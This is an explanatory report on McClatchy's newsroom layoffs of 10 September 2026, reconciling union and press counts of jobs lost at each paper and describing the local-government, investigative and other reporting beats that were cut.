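# McClatchy's newsroom layoffs of September 2026

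## McClatchy and its newsrooms before September 2026

McClatchy is an American newspaper chain with about 30 local papers, including the Miami Herald, The Sacramento Bee and The Kansas City Star. Its owner, the New Jersey hedge fund Chatham Asset Management, bought the company out of bankruptcy in 2020. McClatchy had already cut jobs many times when, on 10 September 2026, it laid off more than 90 unionized journalists and media workers, as well as editors and managers not included in that count.

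### The papers

McClatchy grew out of The Daily Bee, which began publication in Sacramento in 1857. Sources differ on how many papers the chain has. Tofel (2026), in *McClatchy, Cutting Newsrooms, Says the Quiet Part Out Loud*, counted 29 papers in 14 states; two weeks later Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *Cutting Local Journalists, McClatchy Embraces AI Content*, wrote of a 30-newspaper empire. The same difference appeared when the company was sold in 2020. *Chatham Asset Management Acquires The McClatchy Company*, a notice from the buyer's law firm, Paul, Weiss, gives 29 daily newspapers in 14 states, while McClatchy's own announcement (2020) gives 30 news organizations. The totals seem to depend on whether a title such as El Nuevo Herald, the Miami Herald's Spanish-language sister, is counted as a separate paper or as part of another.

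Both totals are probably out of date anyway. On 15 July 2026 the Georgia Trust for Local News, a nonprofit, bought The Macon Telegraph and the Columbus Ledger-Enquirer from McClatchy, as Holfoth (2026) announced in *Georgia Trust for Local News partners with local supporters*. Those were the chain's only Georgia papers. Take them away and the two ways of counting give 27 or 28 papers in 13 states. These are the main titles it kept:

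| State | Papers |
|---|---|
| California | The Sacramento Bee, The Fresno Bee, The Modesto Bee, Merced Sun-Star, The Tribune (San Luis Obispo) |
| Florida | Miami Herald, El Nuevo Herald, Bradenton Herald |
| Idaho | Idaho Statesman (Boise) |
| Illinois | Belleville News-Democrat |
| Kansas | The Wichita Eagle |
| Kentucky | Lexington Herald-Leader |
| Mississippi | Sun Herald (Biloxi) |
| Missouri | The Kansas City Star |
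| North Carolina | The Charlotte Observer, The News & Observer (Raleigh), The Herald-Sun (Durham) |
| Pennsylvania | Centre Daily Times (State College) |
| South Carolina | The State (Columbia), The Sun News (Myrtle Beach), The Herald (Rock Hill), The Island Packet (Hilton Head), The Beaufort Gazette |
| Texas | Fort Worth Star-Telegram |
| Washington | The News Tribune (Tacoma), The Olympian (Olympia), Tri-City Herald (Kennewick), The Bellingham Herald |

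### How a local newsroom works

Most reporters at a local paper have a beat, which is a subject or place they cover continuously, such as city hall, the schools, a university or the courts. A reporter who sits through every council meeting knows which votes are unusual and whom to call about them. Much accountability reporting, which checks how governments, institutions and companies use power and money, starts from that knowledge.

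The Centre Daily Times in Pennsylvania had eight journalists at the start of September 2026, according to the list its staff gave in NewsGuild-CWA's *McClatchy laid off 40% of its unionized workers* (2026): a managing editor, a visuals editor, five news reporters and a sports reporter. One news reporter covered both schools and business, another covered Pennsylvania State University and the town around it, and a third covered 34 of the county's 35 municipalities, plus the county commissioners. A paper of that size doesn't have a second reporter for each beat. The Idaho Statesman was larger, with 18 reporters and four editors by Mills Rodrigo's figures. The Charlotte Observer had two investigative reporters, who spend long stretches on a single subject, though one of them was also the paper's only data specialist.

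Editors assign stories, question reporters about them and decide what runs. Photographers and video producers supply the pictures, and at bigger papers an audience team promotes articles through channels such as newsletters and social media. Much of the work newspapers once did in their own buildings now happens elsewhere. Sicurella (2026), in *2 of Georgia's oldest newspapers acquired, will increase local coverage*, noted that the advertising and sales staff for the Macon and Columbus papers were part of McClatchy's central office, and that much of those papers' content was state and national coverage from the chain's network. McClatchy had also moved page design to an outside contractor. By 2026, a local newsroom consisted largely of people who gather and edit news, so any cuts there would mostly affect them.

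Advertising and what the industry calls consumer revenue, meaning money from readers, mostly subscriptions, pay for these newsrooms. Advertising was long the larger source, and it declined first. Noveck (2026), in *For the US news industry, a tough summer draws to a close*, describes two decades of contraction that began with the internet and the loss of classified ads and continued as social media broke up the audience. Online ad sales did not make up for the loss. An academic at the University of North Carolina, quoted in Anchorage Daily News' *Newspaper giant McClatchy files for bankruptcy, hobbled by debt* (2020), said about 75% of US digital ad money was going to Google and Facebook as of 2015. Sicurella cites a Northwestern University report that close to 3,500 American newspapers stopped publishing in the first quarter of this century, and that print circulation is down 70% from its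 2005 level.

### Knight Ridder, bankruptcy and Chatham

McClatchy entered that decline with an enormous debt, most of it from one purchase. In March 2006 it agreed to pay $4.5 billion in cash and stock for Knight Ridder, a publisher more than twice its size, as Sutel (2006) reported in *McClatchy to sell 12 papers*. MediaPost's *McClatchy Acquires Knight Ridder, Becomes Nation's No. 2* (2006) valued the deal at $6.5 billion, including $2 billion in assumed debt. The purchase would take McClatchy from 12 dailies to 32, even after it sold a dozen of Knight Ridder's, including The Philadelphia Inquirer and the San Jose Mercury News, to pay down its debt. The government required only one of those sales, that of the St. Paul Pioneer Press, which competed with McClatchy's own paper in Minneapolis (Department of Justice, *Justice Department Requires Divestiture in the Acquisition of Knight Ridder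 Inc*, 2006). McClatchy acquired the Miami Herald, the Star-Telegram, the Herald-Leader and the Statesman through the deal.

Many people in the business welcomed the deal because McClatchy had a good name among corporate owners, according to Nieman Lab. Investors were less sure. By the time the deal closed in June 2006, some analysts were calling it a mistake to spend so much on newspapers while circulation and advertising were falling, the broadcaster KSL reported. Gary Pruitt, McClatchy's chief executive, replied that newspapers were still quite profitable and could move online.

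The analysts turned out to be right. Eleven years later, McClatchy still owed $873.7 million, much of it from the Knight Ridder purchase, the journalism institute Poynter (2017) reported. In a company memo, McClatchy (2019) put the debt at $700 million and said it had voluntarily paid nearly $580 million into the pension plan over the years. The plan was still $535 million short in March 2019, and that November McClatchy said it could not make a required payment of $124 million, according to the Anchorage Daily News. The company was gaining digital readers, but they brought in too little money. Digital-only subscriptions rose almost 50% in a year, to 200,000, while total revenue fell 12.1%, the sixth annual decline in a row, according to ABC30's *McClatchy Co., owner of the Fresno Bee, files for Chapter 11 bankruptcy*.

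On 13 February 2020 McClatchy filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets a company keep operating while a court supervises what happens to its debts. Chatham, a holder of McClatchy's senior debt, won the auction for the company that July with a bid of $312 million. McClatchy said this consisted of about $49 million in cash and a "credit bid" of about $263 million, meaning that Chatham gave up that amount of the debt it was owed. A judge approved the sale on 4 August, ending 163 years of control by the McClatchy family.

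Many journalists had reason to be relieved at the time, because the rival bidder, Alden Global Capital, was a hedge fund with a record of deep cuts at its newspapers. McClatchy said in a court filing that Alden would have eliminated roughly 1,000 of McClatchy's 2,800 jobs. About a third of the 2,800 employees, or just over 900, were journalists. Poynter (2020) reported from the same filing that Chatham had pledged to keep all 30 papers open, offer existing staff their jobs at current base pay and honor the union contracts. The pledge was valuable for the handover, but it did not rule out later cuts, and the first came within eight months.

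### Earlier job cuts

Companies cut jobs in several ways, which news reports often count together. In a layoff, the company decides to end someone's job. In a buyout, it pays employees who agree to leave. A furlough is temporary unpaid leave. A frozen position is a vacancy the company decides not to fill, which eliminates a job without dismissing anyone.

McClatchy was cutting jobs before Chatham arrived. It cut a tenth of its workforce in 2008, during the recession. *Latest Round of Layoffs Hits Sacramento Bee* (Young, 2018) reported that layoffs and buyouts at The Sacramento Bee in April 2018 affected 15 editorial staff and eight people in production and on the copy desk. Four months later, McClatchy cut about 3.5% of its staff across the company, nearly 140 employees. Chief executive Craig Forman blamed falling print advertising and new newsprint tariffs in a memo quoted in TheWrap's *McClatchy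 Newspapers Lay Off Nearly 4 Percent of Staff in Cost-Cutting Move*.

In February 2019, Forman offered voluntary buyouts to about 450 people, a tenth of the staff, Jones (2019) reported. More layoffs and buyouts followed that year, and 12 of the chain's markets lost their Saturday print editions, according to Poynter (2019).

Hare (2021) gives the fullest tally of McClatchy's cuts in 2020 and early 2021. The company laid off 84 furloughed employees, closed seven offices, and cut more than 200 jobs by shutting printing plants in North Carolina and Kansas City. In March 2021, under Chatham's ownership, it outsourced page design and typesetting to Express KCS, eliminating at least 26 jobs. The company said this would free its newsrooms to concentrate on local reporting.

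Over the next five years, rounds of layoffs were smaller or less well documented. In July 2023 McClatchy dismissed the editorial cartoonists at its Charlotte, Sacramento and Lexington papers on the same day. In December 2024 Chatham merged a magazine publisher it also owned into McClatchy, and the following May the combined company closed four of the magazines and laid off their staffs. The cuts to newspaper journalists were larger in November 2025, when McClatchy shut its Washington bureau, whose Knight Ridder forerunner was widely respected for doubting the official case for the Iraq war. It also eliminated its real-time news operation, which covered breaking stories for the chain, and laid off opinion journalists in Fresno, California, and Columbia, South Carolina, among other places. American Press Institute's *Washington withdrawal* describes that round but doesn't give the number of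 people laid off. The Georgia sale in July 2026 removed two more newsrooms from the chain, but the buyer offered jobs to all but two of their staff.

McClatchy has since said that it kept up its investment in local reporters during these five years. That may be true in cash terms. The company says its local news spending stayed largely flat, but Tofel points out that flat spending over five years amounts to a cut of a bit over 20% after inflation.

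Whether September 2026 was McClatchy's worst round of layoffs in years depends on which jobs are counted. Of the rounds since Chatham took over that have a published number, none cut nearly as many journalists. November 2025 is the most likely to rival it, but that round can't be ranked without a figure. Counting jobs of every kind, the company lost more in 2020, mostly at printing plants. It also cut nearly 140 jobs in August 2018, more than the 90-odd union jobs known to have been lost in 2026, but the 2018 figure covers every department of a company that then employed some 4,000 people. The several cuts of 2019 also make comparisons with the years before the bankruptcy uncertain.

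### The unions

The NewsGuild-CWA is the main union for American newspaper journalists. Its local guilds negotiate contracts with management, each covering one paper or a group of papers. A contract sets pay and working conditions, and usually some rules for layoffs. If a guild thinks management has broken its contract, it files a grievance, a formal claim that can go to an outside arbitrator. Several McClatchy guilds filed grievances in 2026 over the content scaling agent, an AI tool that rewrites reporters' articles as summaries and other versions. Most editors and managers are outside the guilds, so a union's count of lost jobs normally leaves them out.

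Union membership at McClatchy spread quickly after the bankruptcy. In February 2020 NewsGuild-CWA represented about 150 employees at six of the chain's publications, according to its *McClatchy bankruptcy is another warning* (2020). By September 2026 it represented staff at 17, including the Miami Herald and El Nuevo Herald, the Bradenton Herald, the Sacramento and Fresno Bees, The Kansas City Star, The Charlotte Observer, the Fort Worth Star-Telegram and the Centre Daily Times. Five of the 17 share the Pacific Northwest Newspaper Guild: the Idaho Statesman, where staff walked out in May 2026, and the four Washington papers.

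The number of McClatchy workers the Guild represented is less certain. The Guild's statement of 11 September 2026 puts the 90-plus layoffs at about 40% of the McClatchy workers it represents, which implies a total of roughly 225. Noveck, reporting for the Associated Press and also relying on the union, gives about 30%, which implies 300. The Guild's written figure is the more direct of the two. At the northwestern papers, the regional guild counted 17 layoffs as 33% of its members, according to KIVI's *Idaho Statesman hit by McClatchy layoffs, 10 Idaho journalists affected*, so it had about 50 members there.

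Even 300 is far below the roughly 900 journalists McClatchy employed in 2020. Some of the difference must be jobs lost since then, and some is editors, but many of the rest worked at papers without a union. Mills Rodrigo counts 13 such papers, which fits a chain of 30, but without the Georgia titles the number is more likely 10 or 11. These papers had no guild to count any layoffs in September.

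## How many jobs were lost, and at which papers

McClatchy is not known to have published a total for the layoffs of 10 September 2026. The NewsGuild counted more than 90 unionized staff who lost their jobs. Press reports point to at least six more people outside that count, so the total is probably around 100 or higher.

### The day of the layoffs

McClatchy notified all the laid-off employees on a single Thursday, Noveck reported. The news then came out paper by paper, much of it from those employees and their unions.

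McClatchy laid off Amber Gaudet and several colleagues at the Charlotte Observer hours before a North Carolina Press Association ceremony that was to honor their work, according to LoGiurato (2026) in *The McClatchy Massacre*, a report for the media newsletter Status. That same morning, the paper had published Gaudet's investigation of an alleged fraud by a log-cabin company. Staff told LoGiurato the process was haphazard, and one editor said it amounted to "slicing out" the company's "vital organs".

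By the afternoon of the layoffs, five journalists at the Lexington Herald-Leader in Kentucky, including the politics editor, had posted on social media that they had been laid off. In an email, management attributed the Lexington layoffs to a change in newsroom structure. Alex Acquisto, a reporter and guild representative who lost her job that day, shared the email with Kentucky Public Radio, whose story WKYU published as *McClatchy guts Lexington Herald-Leader newsroom, among nationwide layoffs*. The Pacific Northwest Newspaper Guild announced 17 layoffs in Idaho and Washington, also on social media.

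Later in the day Greg Farmer, McClatchy's executive vice president of local news, sent staff a memo explaining the decision. Katie Robertson, a New York Times reporter, posted it publicly, and Patton (2026) quoted it that afternoon in *McClatchy Guts Newsrooms Nationwide Months After Controversial Push to AI*. The passages that reporters have quoted give reasons for the layoffs but not the number of people laid off. The Associated Press and Kentucky Public Radio both asked McClatchy for comment and got no reply.

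The known figures therefore come from unions, from current and former staff, or from unnamed sources. Some later articles attribute a figure to McClatchy instead. In *McClatchy Media lays off 30% of workers*, a story in the University of Idaho's student newspaper, Mitchell (2026) writes that McClatchy said it would lay off 90 unionized employees. Tofel writes that management confirmed a reported 90. Both numbers almost certainly came from the union.

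### The union's total

NewsGuild-CWA reported on Friday morning that McClatchy had laid off more than 90 unionized journalists and media workers across 17 publications. Poynter also reported more than 90, in a passage quoted by the local politics blog Tony's Kansas City in *Kansas City Star Parent Company Suffers More Layoffs* (2026). Poynter relied on estimates from the unions at the various papers, so its figure isn't an independent check.

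Poynter counted at least 13 papers in eight states. Details published since then raise the count to 14 papers in nine states, still short of the NewsGuild's figure of 17. The NewsGuild represents staff at 17 publications, so it may have been describing where its members work, not only where jobs were lost. The union's account of Washington state supports this reading. Seven reporters lost their jobs there, five of whom worked in Tacoma and the surrounding county. The other two seem to be an environmental reporter near the Canadian border and a Spanish-speaking reporter in the east of the state. That would leave none at The Olympian, McClatchy's fourth paper in Washington.

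### The count by paper

Local counts can differ by a few jobs because a guild counts only the people it represents. The Kansas City Star laid off seven people, six of them union members. Ujiyediin (2026), in *Kansas City Star layoffs left the region with even less government accountability*, a report for the public radio station KCUR, gives the total as seven. Mike Hendricks, a former Star reporter whose post appears in Tony's Kansas City's *TKC Told You So* (2026), heard from several sources that it was seven, all but one of them in the union. A fundraiser for the laid-off staff, quoted in Tony's Kansas City's *Kansas City Star GoFundMe Begs For Donations After Layoffs* (2026), gives six, all of them union members.

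The table combines such local counts. Its Boise figures come from Columbia Journalism Review's *McClatchy’s Post-Layoff Future* (2026) and from Idaho News 6, the news operation of television station KIVI.

| Paper | Jobs cut | Share of staff | Whom the figure covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miami Herald and El Nuevo Herald | 32 | Not given | 28 layoffs and 4 frozen positions | Noveck |
| Miami Herald (second count) | 25 | Roughly a quarter of the newsroom | 20 unionized journalists and 5 managers | Columbia Journalism Review |
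| Lexington Herald-Leader | 13 | More than half of positions | 7 news reporters, 3 sports reporters, 2 visual journalists, 1 editor | WKYU |
| Idaho Statesman (Boise) | 10 | 45% of guild members (10 of 22) | Unionized staff | Columbia Journalism Review, Idaho News 6 |
| The four Washington papers | 7 | About a quarter of guild members, by calculation | Unionized reporters | NewsGuild-CWA, Idaho News 6 |
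| The Charlotte Observer | About 8 | Unknown | Journalists | LoGiurato |
| The Kansas City Star | 7 | Unknown | 6 union members and 1 other | Tony's Kansas City, Ujiyediin |
| Fort Worth Star-Telegram | At least 4 | Unknown | Reporters | NewsGuild-CWA |
| Bradenton Herald | 3 | Half (3 of 6) | A photojournalist, a reporter, and an editor who also reported | NewsGuild-CWA |
| Centre Daily Times (State College) | 3 | 38% of the newsroom (3 of 8) | News reporters | NewsGuild-CWA |
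| The Fresno Bee | At least 1 | Unknown | Unionized staff | NewsGuild-CWA |
| The Sacramento Bee | Unknown | Unknown | Unionized staff | NewsGuild-CWA, Noveck |

The local figures for unionized staff add up to about 74, assuming Lexington's editor was not in the union. The NewsGuild's total is at least 91, so 17 or more of the lost union jobs can't yet be matched to a paper. Many of them were probably in Sacramento. The others may have been in Fresno, in Fort Worth if more than four people lost their jobs there, or at a union paper that no report has named.

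Columbia Journalism Review wrote, without naming the papers, that some newsrooms lost three unionized reporters while others lost eight or twelve. The loss of three fits State College, and the loss of eight fits Charlotte. The loss of twelve could equally have been at Lexington, not counting its editor, or at Sacramento.

Miami lost the most people, but the share of its staff that it lost is among the lowest known. The Bradenton Herald lost only three people, which left it with one editor and two reporters. The State College paper lost three of its eight people, and all three were among its five news reporters.

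Lexington lost heavily by either measure, though one early report suggests a smaller share. Patton wrote on the day of the layoffs that papers in Miami, Kentucky and the Pacific Northwest had lost as much as 30% of their staff. Thirteen people would be 30% of a staff of about 43. WKYU reported that McClatchy had eliminated most of the positions at the Herald-Leader, which means the paper had no more than 25 before the cuts. Kentucky Public Radio's version is better for Lexington because it had a source among the laid-off staff and updated its story with the number of journalists affected.

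### Miami

Noveck reports 32 lost jobs in Miami, citing an unnamed person familiar with the situation. Four of those were vacant positions that had been frozen, which leaves 28 layoffs, three more than the 25 that Columbia Journalism Review reported.

The other three are harder to identify. The 32 jobs include El Nuevo Herald's entire writing staff, and the version of the story on the website of Miami's public radio station, Noveck's *More than 30 journalist jobs eliminated at Miami Herald, El Nuevo Herald* (2026), names both papers in its headline. Columbia Journalism Review mentions only the Miami Herald, so it may have missed a few people at El Nuevo Herald. Or the three may have been neither managers nor unionized. Either way, McClatchy laid off between 25 and 28 people in Miami, and the total of 32 lost jobs includes vacant positions.

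The percentages also depend on which jobs are counted. If 25 people were roughly a quarter of the newsroom, it had about 100 staff, and 28 layoffs would be 28%. Adding the four vacancies to both figures would give 32 jobs out of 104, or 31%, close to Patton's "as much as 30%". Reaching more than a third requires a smaller base, such as the unionized staff alone, but the 32 jobs include managers and vacant posts as well as union members. The best estimate of the share of working journalists who lost their jobs is a quarter or slightly more.

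### Boise and Washington

It is undisputed that ten people lost their jobs at the Idaho Statesman, but the reported share of the newsroom ranges from a third to nearly half.

The lower share, the Pacific Northwest Newspaper Guild's 33%, covers the Statesman and the four Washington papers together. Idaho News 6 reported it correctly, but in a story mainly about the Statesman, so a reader could easily take it for the Boise figure. For Boise alone, Columbia Journalism Review gives ten of 22 guild members, or 45%.

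The guild's reported membership of 22 equals the total in Mills Rodrigo's article, which counted 18 reporters and four editors at the Statesman before the cuts. Editors are usually outside a guild, so one of the two writers may have confused the guild's membership with the whole newsroom. If only the 18 reporters were in the guild, and all ten layoffs came from among them, the share laid off would be 56%. Both counts may also be right and the match a coincidence, since the Statesman's guild includes photographers and columnists as well as reporters. In each case, the paper lost about half of its journalists below the rank of editor.

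The regional percentage implies that the regional guild had roughly 51 members. Of these, 22 were in Boise, which leaves about 29 in Washington, where seven layoffs would be about 24%. McClatchy therefore cut the Statesman's union staff at almost twice the rate of its Washington papers, although five of the seven Washington jobs were in and around Tacoma.

These are all counts of announced layoffs, and people did not leave at once. A week later, Bryan Clark, an opinion columnist and one of the ten laid off in Boise, told Columbia Journalism Review that staff there still hoped the company would bring people back.

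### 30% or 40%

The union said the 90-plus layoffs covered 40% of the McClatchy workers it represented, which would mean it represented about 225. The Associated Press put the share at 30%, which would mean about 300. Noveck gave the lower share in a sentence otherwise nearly identical to the union's, and the online version of the AP story links to the union statement, which has 40% in its headline. The union may have given AP a corrected figure, AP may have calculated its own, or someone may have made a mistake.

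The union may instead have used two totals, one for everyone its contracts cover and one for its members only. In the United States a worker can be covered by a guild contract without joining the guild, and in several states where McClatchy has papers, including Florida and Texas, workers who don't join don't have to pay the union anything. If the contracts covered about 300 people and about 225 of them had joined, the same 90 layoffs would be about 30% of the covered workers and 40% of the members. This is a guess, but it would explain why both numbers came from the same organization within a day.

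A loss of 30% looks more likely than the union's figure because it fits the local figures better, although the union's own statement would normally be the better source on its membership. The northwestern papers had about 51 members and lost a third of them. If Miami's guild lost a quarter of its members, in line with the newsroom as a whole, it had about 80. A 40% loss would put the national total at about 225, so the remaining papers would have had fewer than 100 members between them and lost about 54, well over half. Lexington may have lost that large a share, but Charlotte, Kansas City, Fort Worth, Fresno and Sacramento would also have to have lost roughly that share on average. A 30% loss would put the total at about 300, and those remaining papers would have lost a little under a third. Poynter also singled out some papers for losing upwards of 40% of their newsroom staff, which would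 be odd if 40% had been the average. The estimate for Miami is rough, so none of this rules out the union's figure.

Both percentages are shares of unionized staff, which some writers failed to mention. Mitchell's article includes this qualification in the text, but its headline refers only to 30% of workers. Editor and Publisher's *Whither McClatchy, a once great newspaper company* (2026), an opinion column by Brier Dudley of The Seattle Times, puts the firings at nearly a third of the chain's remaining journalists. That would be correct only if McClatchy had about 300 journalists. The union alone represented between 225 and 300 people, and the company also had editors, managers and 10 or 11 papers without a union. The share for the whole chain must be lower than a third unless those papers had heavy, unreported cuts.

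### Jobs outside the union's count

The NewsGuild did not try to count every layoff. Five managers in Miami and one non-member in Kansas City also lost their jobs, and Lexington's editor was probably outside the guild too. Adding the six people in Miami and Kansas City to the union's minimum of 91 gives about 97 layoffs. The three unexplained Miami layoffs would raise this to 100, and Miami's four frozen positions would bring the number of lost jobs to 104. Other papers may also have frozen vacancies, but sources give a number only for Miami.

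The biggest gap in the counts is the 10 or 11 papers without a union. The NewsGuild's total would not include layoffs there, nor would Poynter's, which also relied on unions. McClatchy may have laid off no one at these papers, or the layoffs may have gone unreported. The company could settle this by publishing its own number.

Dudley's column dates the layoffs to late September, which, read literally, would mean a second round two weeks after the first. It is much more likely to be a loose date for the same event. The column's "nearly a third" resembles the percentages reported for 10 September, and the Lexington layoffs, announced that day, took effect two weeks later. Tofel, writing on 24 September, still gave 90 layoffs at 17 papers. Ujiyediin reported on 29 September that seven Kansas City journalists lost their jobs that month, the same number Hendricks had given for the layoffs of 10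 September. There is less evidence for the weeks between then and 6 November, when executives presented their AI plan to staff. A second round on the scale of the first would probably have made national news, but a few more layoffs or unfilled vacancies at individual papers could have gone unreported.

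## Which reporting jobs were cut

Among the cut jobs that published accounts identify, more covered local government than any other subject. The McClatchy papers in Tacoma, Miami and Bradenton no longer have a city hall reporter, and those in State College, Lexington and Kansas City lost much of their government reporting. The company also laid off investigative reporters in Charlotte and Tacoma, most of the staff of its Spanish-language papers in Miami and Fresno, and some photographers and sports journalists.

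McClatchy does not appear to have released a list of the beats it cut. Most descriptions come from the NewsGuild-CWA statement of 11 September, for which staff at each paper wrote about their laid-off colleagues. They knew the work well, but they were also protesting the layoffs, and some of their claims need qualifying. Lewis (2026), in the Miami Today column *The really big story that eluded Miami’s biggest news team*, noted that national outlets had reported the Miami Herald's layoffs but the Herald had not. Other newsrooms have confirmed many of the losses in Lexington, Bellingham and Miami, and some of those in Charlotte and Kansas City. For Bradenton, State College and Fort Worth, the union is the only source on what work the laid-off staff did.

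These accounts cover about half of the hundred or so people who lost their jobs. They include no beats in Sacramento and few in Boise. Bryan Clark, a columnist laid off in Boise, told Columbia Journalism Review that the cuts would have a "crippling impact" on the information available to people there. Mills Rodrigo reports that three of the Idaho Statesman's four editors and ten reporters lost their jobs. That would put the Boise total at 13, rather than the guild's count of ten, and leave nine people to produce the paper.

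### Local government and schools

Tacoma's daily, The News Tribune, no longer has a dedicated reporter for city hall, the Pierce County government or the schools, according to the union. One person had covered both city hall and the schools, Mills Rodrigo reported. Kristine Sherred, who covers food for the paper and chairs the Washington guild, told Mills Rodrigo that staff were "utterly confused" about how a local paper could continue without city hall coverage.

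Tacoma's city government was about to make unusually large decisions about a $40 million deficit in its general fund. Janavel (2026), in *Tacoma, WA considers job cuts, taxes to address $40M budget deficit*, reported for a Seattle television station on proposals to eliminate up to 100 city jobs, end public safety programs and raise business fees. In November, Sanford (2026) reported for the public radio station KNKX, in *Tacoma City Council cuts more than 100 positions to address budget deficit*, that the council had cut more than 100 positions, about half of them already vacant because of a hiring freeze.

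Other newsrooms still provide some coverage of Tacoma's city government. A budget is probably the easiest city story for them to cover, since the city publishes the figures and schedules the vote. Zoning disputes, contracts and school board decisions are harder to follow without a regular reporter. The union, whose members had just lost colleagues, also warned that the suburbs and rural towns around Tacoma would become "a veritable news desert", with hardly any local news. That prediction is more plausible for the small towns than for the city, which two broadcasters were still covering.

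McClatchy laid off Tess Riski, the Miami Herald's city hall reporter, according to *Massive Layoffs at Miami Herald and El Nuevo Herald* (Alvarez, 2026), a report for the Cuban news site CubaHeadlines that draws partly on The New York Times. Alvarez writes that the Herald no longer has reporters dedicated to the cities of Miami and Miami Beach, or anyone who covers only politics. The union told the Associated Press that the Herald had also lost all its reporters covering Broward, the county immediately to the north, which has about two million people.

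The Herald's deputy investigations editor, Carol Marbin Miller, who kept her job, told the Times that Miami was "on the brink of becoming a news desert". She also said that too few people remained at the Herald to cover even a fraction of what the area needs. Other newsrooms still cover local government. Miami Today reports on both the city and the county. On 30 September, the day it published Lewis's column, it also reported on a $750 million lawsuit by Miami-Dade County over a fire at an incinerator, and on the caseload of the city's first inspector general. The public radio station WLRN covers local government too, and Broward has its own daily, the South Florida Sun Sentinel. But nothing suggests that any of these newsrooms has hired more reporters to make up for the Herald's losses.

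The Herald's federal courts reporter, Jay Weaver, retired at about the same time, so his departure was not one of the layoffs. WLRN reported it four days after the layoffs in *After 2 Pulitzers and 27 years covering federal courts, Jay Weaver retires* (2026). The paper still lost an experienced reporter of government misconduct and crime, and it's unclear whether anyone has taken over the beat.

The Bradenton Herald, on Florida's Gulf coast, lost the two people who, according to the union, covered local government. One was an accountability reporter who covered the city and Manatee County. The other was an editor who also reported on local government, the environment, water quality and development. Staff wrote that none of the three people remaining would cover local government, and that residents could not get this reporting elsewhere. No outside source confirms the second claim.

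At the Centre Daily Times in State College, Pennsylvania, McClatchy laid off the reporters for schools and business, for Penn State and the town, and for local government in every other municipality in Centre County. At the time, Penn State was preparing to close seven of its branch campuses, and State College was making the first major revision to its zoning code in more than 50 years.

The paper's two remaining news reporters could take over some of this work. Staff wrote that they did not know what coverage would look like and "struggled to cover it all before". Penn State has a student newspaper, The Daily Collegian, so the university will still be covered. The small townships are a bigger worry because one person was already responsible for nearly all of them.

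Noveck reports that the Kansas City Star lost a team of government accountability reporters, but does not say how many people were on it or which governments they covered. Only seven people left the Star, so the team cannot have been large. Ujiyediin also says the layoffs left the region with less scrutiny of government, so the loss is not in much doubt.

In Lexington, Kentucky, the layoffs at the Herald-Leader included city government reporter Adrian Paul Bryant, politics reporter Hannah Pinski and politics editor Tessa Duvall. The paper still has two reporters who cover city and state government, according to WKYU, which puts it in a better position than the papers in Tacoma and Bradenton. Kentucky Public Radio, a collaboration of stations that includes one in the Lexington area, also has a statehouse reporter. It is not clear how many reporters from other newsrooms regularly cover Lexington's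 city council.

The Charlotte Observer lost reporters on education, public safety and transportation, according to the union, which did not name them or say whether colleagues would take on their subjects. In Texas, the Fort Worth Star-Telegram lost a general reporter who had covered school board meetings, wheat farmers and billion-dollar government contracts. It also lost a "service journalism" reporter, who answered readers' questions on subjects such as state laws and surveillance technology. A paper needs reporters like these two to cover a school board or explain a new law when no specialist is free.

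The layoff of an accountability reporter at the Fresno Bee is odd because McClatchy had advertised a similar job in Fresno five months earlier, in April 2026. McClatchy's *Fresno Civic Watchdog Reporter* (2026) sought someone to explain how decisions by those in power in Fresno affected ordinary residents. It called the role "not your traditional City Hall reporter job" because it went beyond covering routine government business and meetings. The union said the reporter who was laid off had won the region's top journalism prize two years running. That reporter was therefore probably at the paper before April, so these are likely to be two different jobs. It is unclear whether anyone was hired for the new one, or still holds it.

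Jon Schleuss, the NewsGuild's president, told Mills Rodrigo that "a lot of the people" McClatchy laid off were accountability journalists. The individual cases support this. But a union describing its losses would naturally mention government reporters first, and the half of those laid off who haven't been identified may have held a different mix of jobs.

### Investigations and data

The clearest loss of investigative work was in Charlotte, where the Observer laid off its only two investigative reporters, who had arrived in October 2025. According to the union, they had reported on bad doctors, assaults on city bus drivers, and a log-cabin company whose customers accused it of fraud. They also examined how the Charlotte-Mecklenburg police handled the case of a 16-year-old Black girl found hanging in a churchyard. A photographer who worked on that investigation also lost their job.

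LoGiurato independently confirms that this work included Amber Gaudet's log-cabin series. The union calls the company in the series fraudulent, but LoGiurato says only that it was accused of fraud, which is the safer wording.

Less than eight weeks before the November midterm elections, McClatchy cut the job of an investigative reporter who was also the Observer's data specialist. The reporter managed the paper's election data and made charts and checked numbers for the rest of the newsroom. Education and police reporters, for example, would have gone to this person for help with a spreadsheet. The reporter also regularly published analyses of arrests by Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which the union says readers liked.

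In Tacoma, the company laid off an award-winning investigative reporter who had written about a street that police had nicknamed "Tacoma's deadliest". The reporter linked the violence there to failed city policies, neglect and persistent poverty. The union says the reporter "was told that readers didn't care", but it doesn't say who said this or give the exact words.

McClatchy kept investigative reporting at some of its papers. The Miami Herald kept Marbin Miller, and Ariane Lange was still an investigative reporter at The Sacramento Bee in October. These examples don't show how large either paper's investigative team is now. Both papers seem much bigger than The Charlotte Observer, with its two-person investigative staff, and can lose people and still do investigative reporting.

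Other newsrooms also have a harder time making up for a lost investigative reporter than for a lost beat reporter. They can send someone to a scheduled city council meeting, but they generally don't know what an investigative reporter would have looked into next. No account names a Charlotte or Tacoma outlet that has taken up the unfinished work.

### Environment, housing, health and business

The union wrote that the part of Washington state near the Canadian border had lost an "environmental watchdog". The local news site Salish Current identified this reporter as Jack Belcher of The Bellingham Herald, who also covered transportation and breaking news.

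The Herald had also lost Rachel Showalter, who reported on housing and homelessness and did some editing. Fletcher writes in *Bellingham Herald newsroom staff cut by a third* (2026) that the company told Showalter and Belcher about the cuts by video call on 10 September. Showalter left about two weeks later, and Belcher was due to stay until 11 October. Their departures left a senior editor and four reporters. Salish Current covers local civic affairs and the environment, with a section on land and water, so Bellingham has at least one other source for much of what Belcher and Showalter covered.

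The union's list does not include Showalter. Showalter's job, Belcher's, the five in Tacoma and one at the Tri-City Herald add up to eight in Washington, one more than the union's total of seven reporters. The union may have left Showalter out because of Showalter's editing work, or it may have counted one too many in Tacoma.

Two other papers lost people who covered land and water use along with other subjects. The Bradenton editor who reported on local government also covered the environment and water quality. The Fort Worth reporter assigned to the suburbs followed data center construction in the fast-growing Dallas-Fort Worth area. Planning and permits for such projects often go through suburban councils, which the bigger news organizations in a region have less reason to watch closely.

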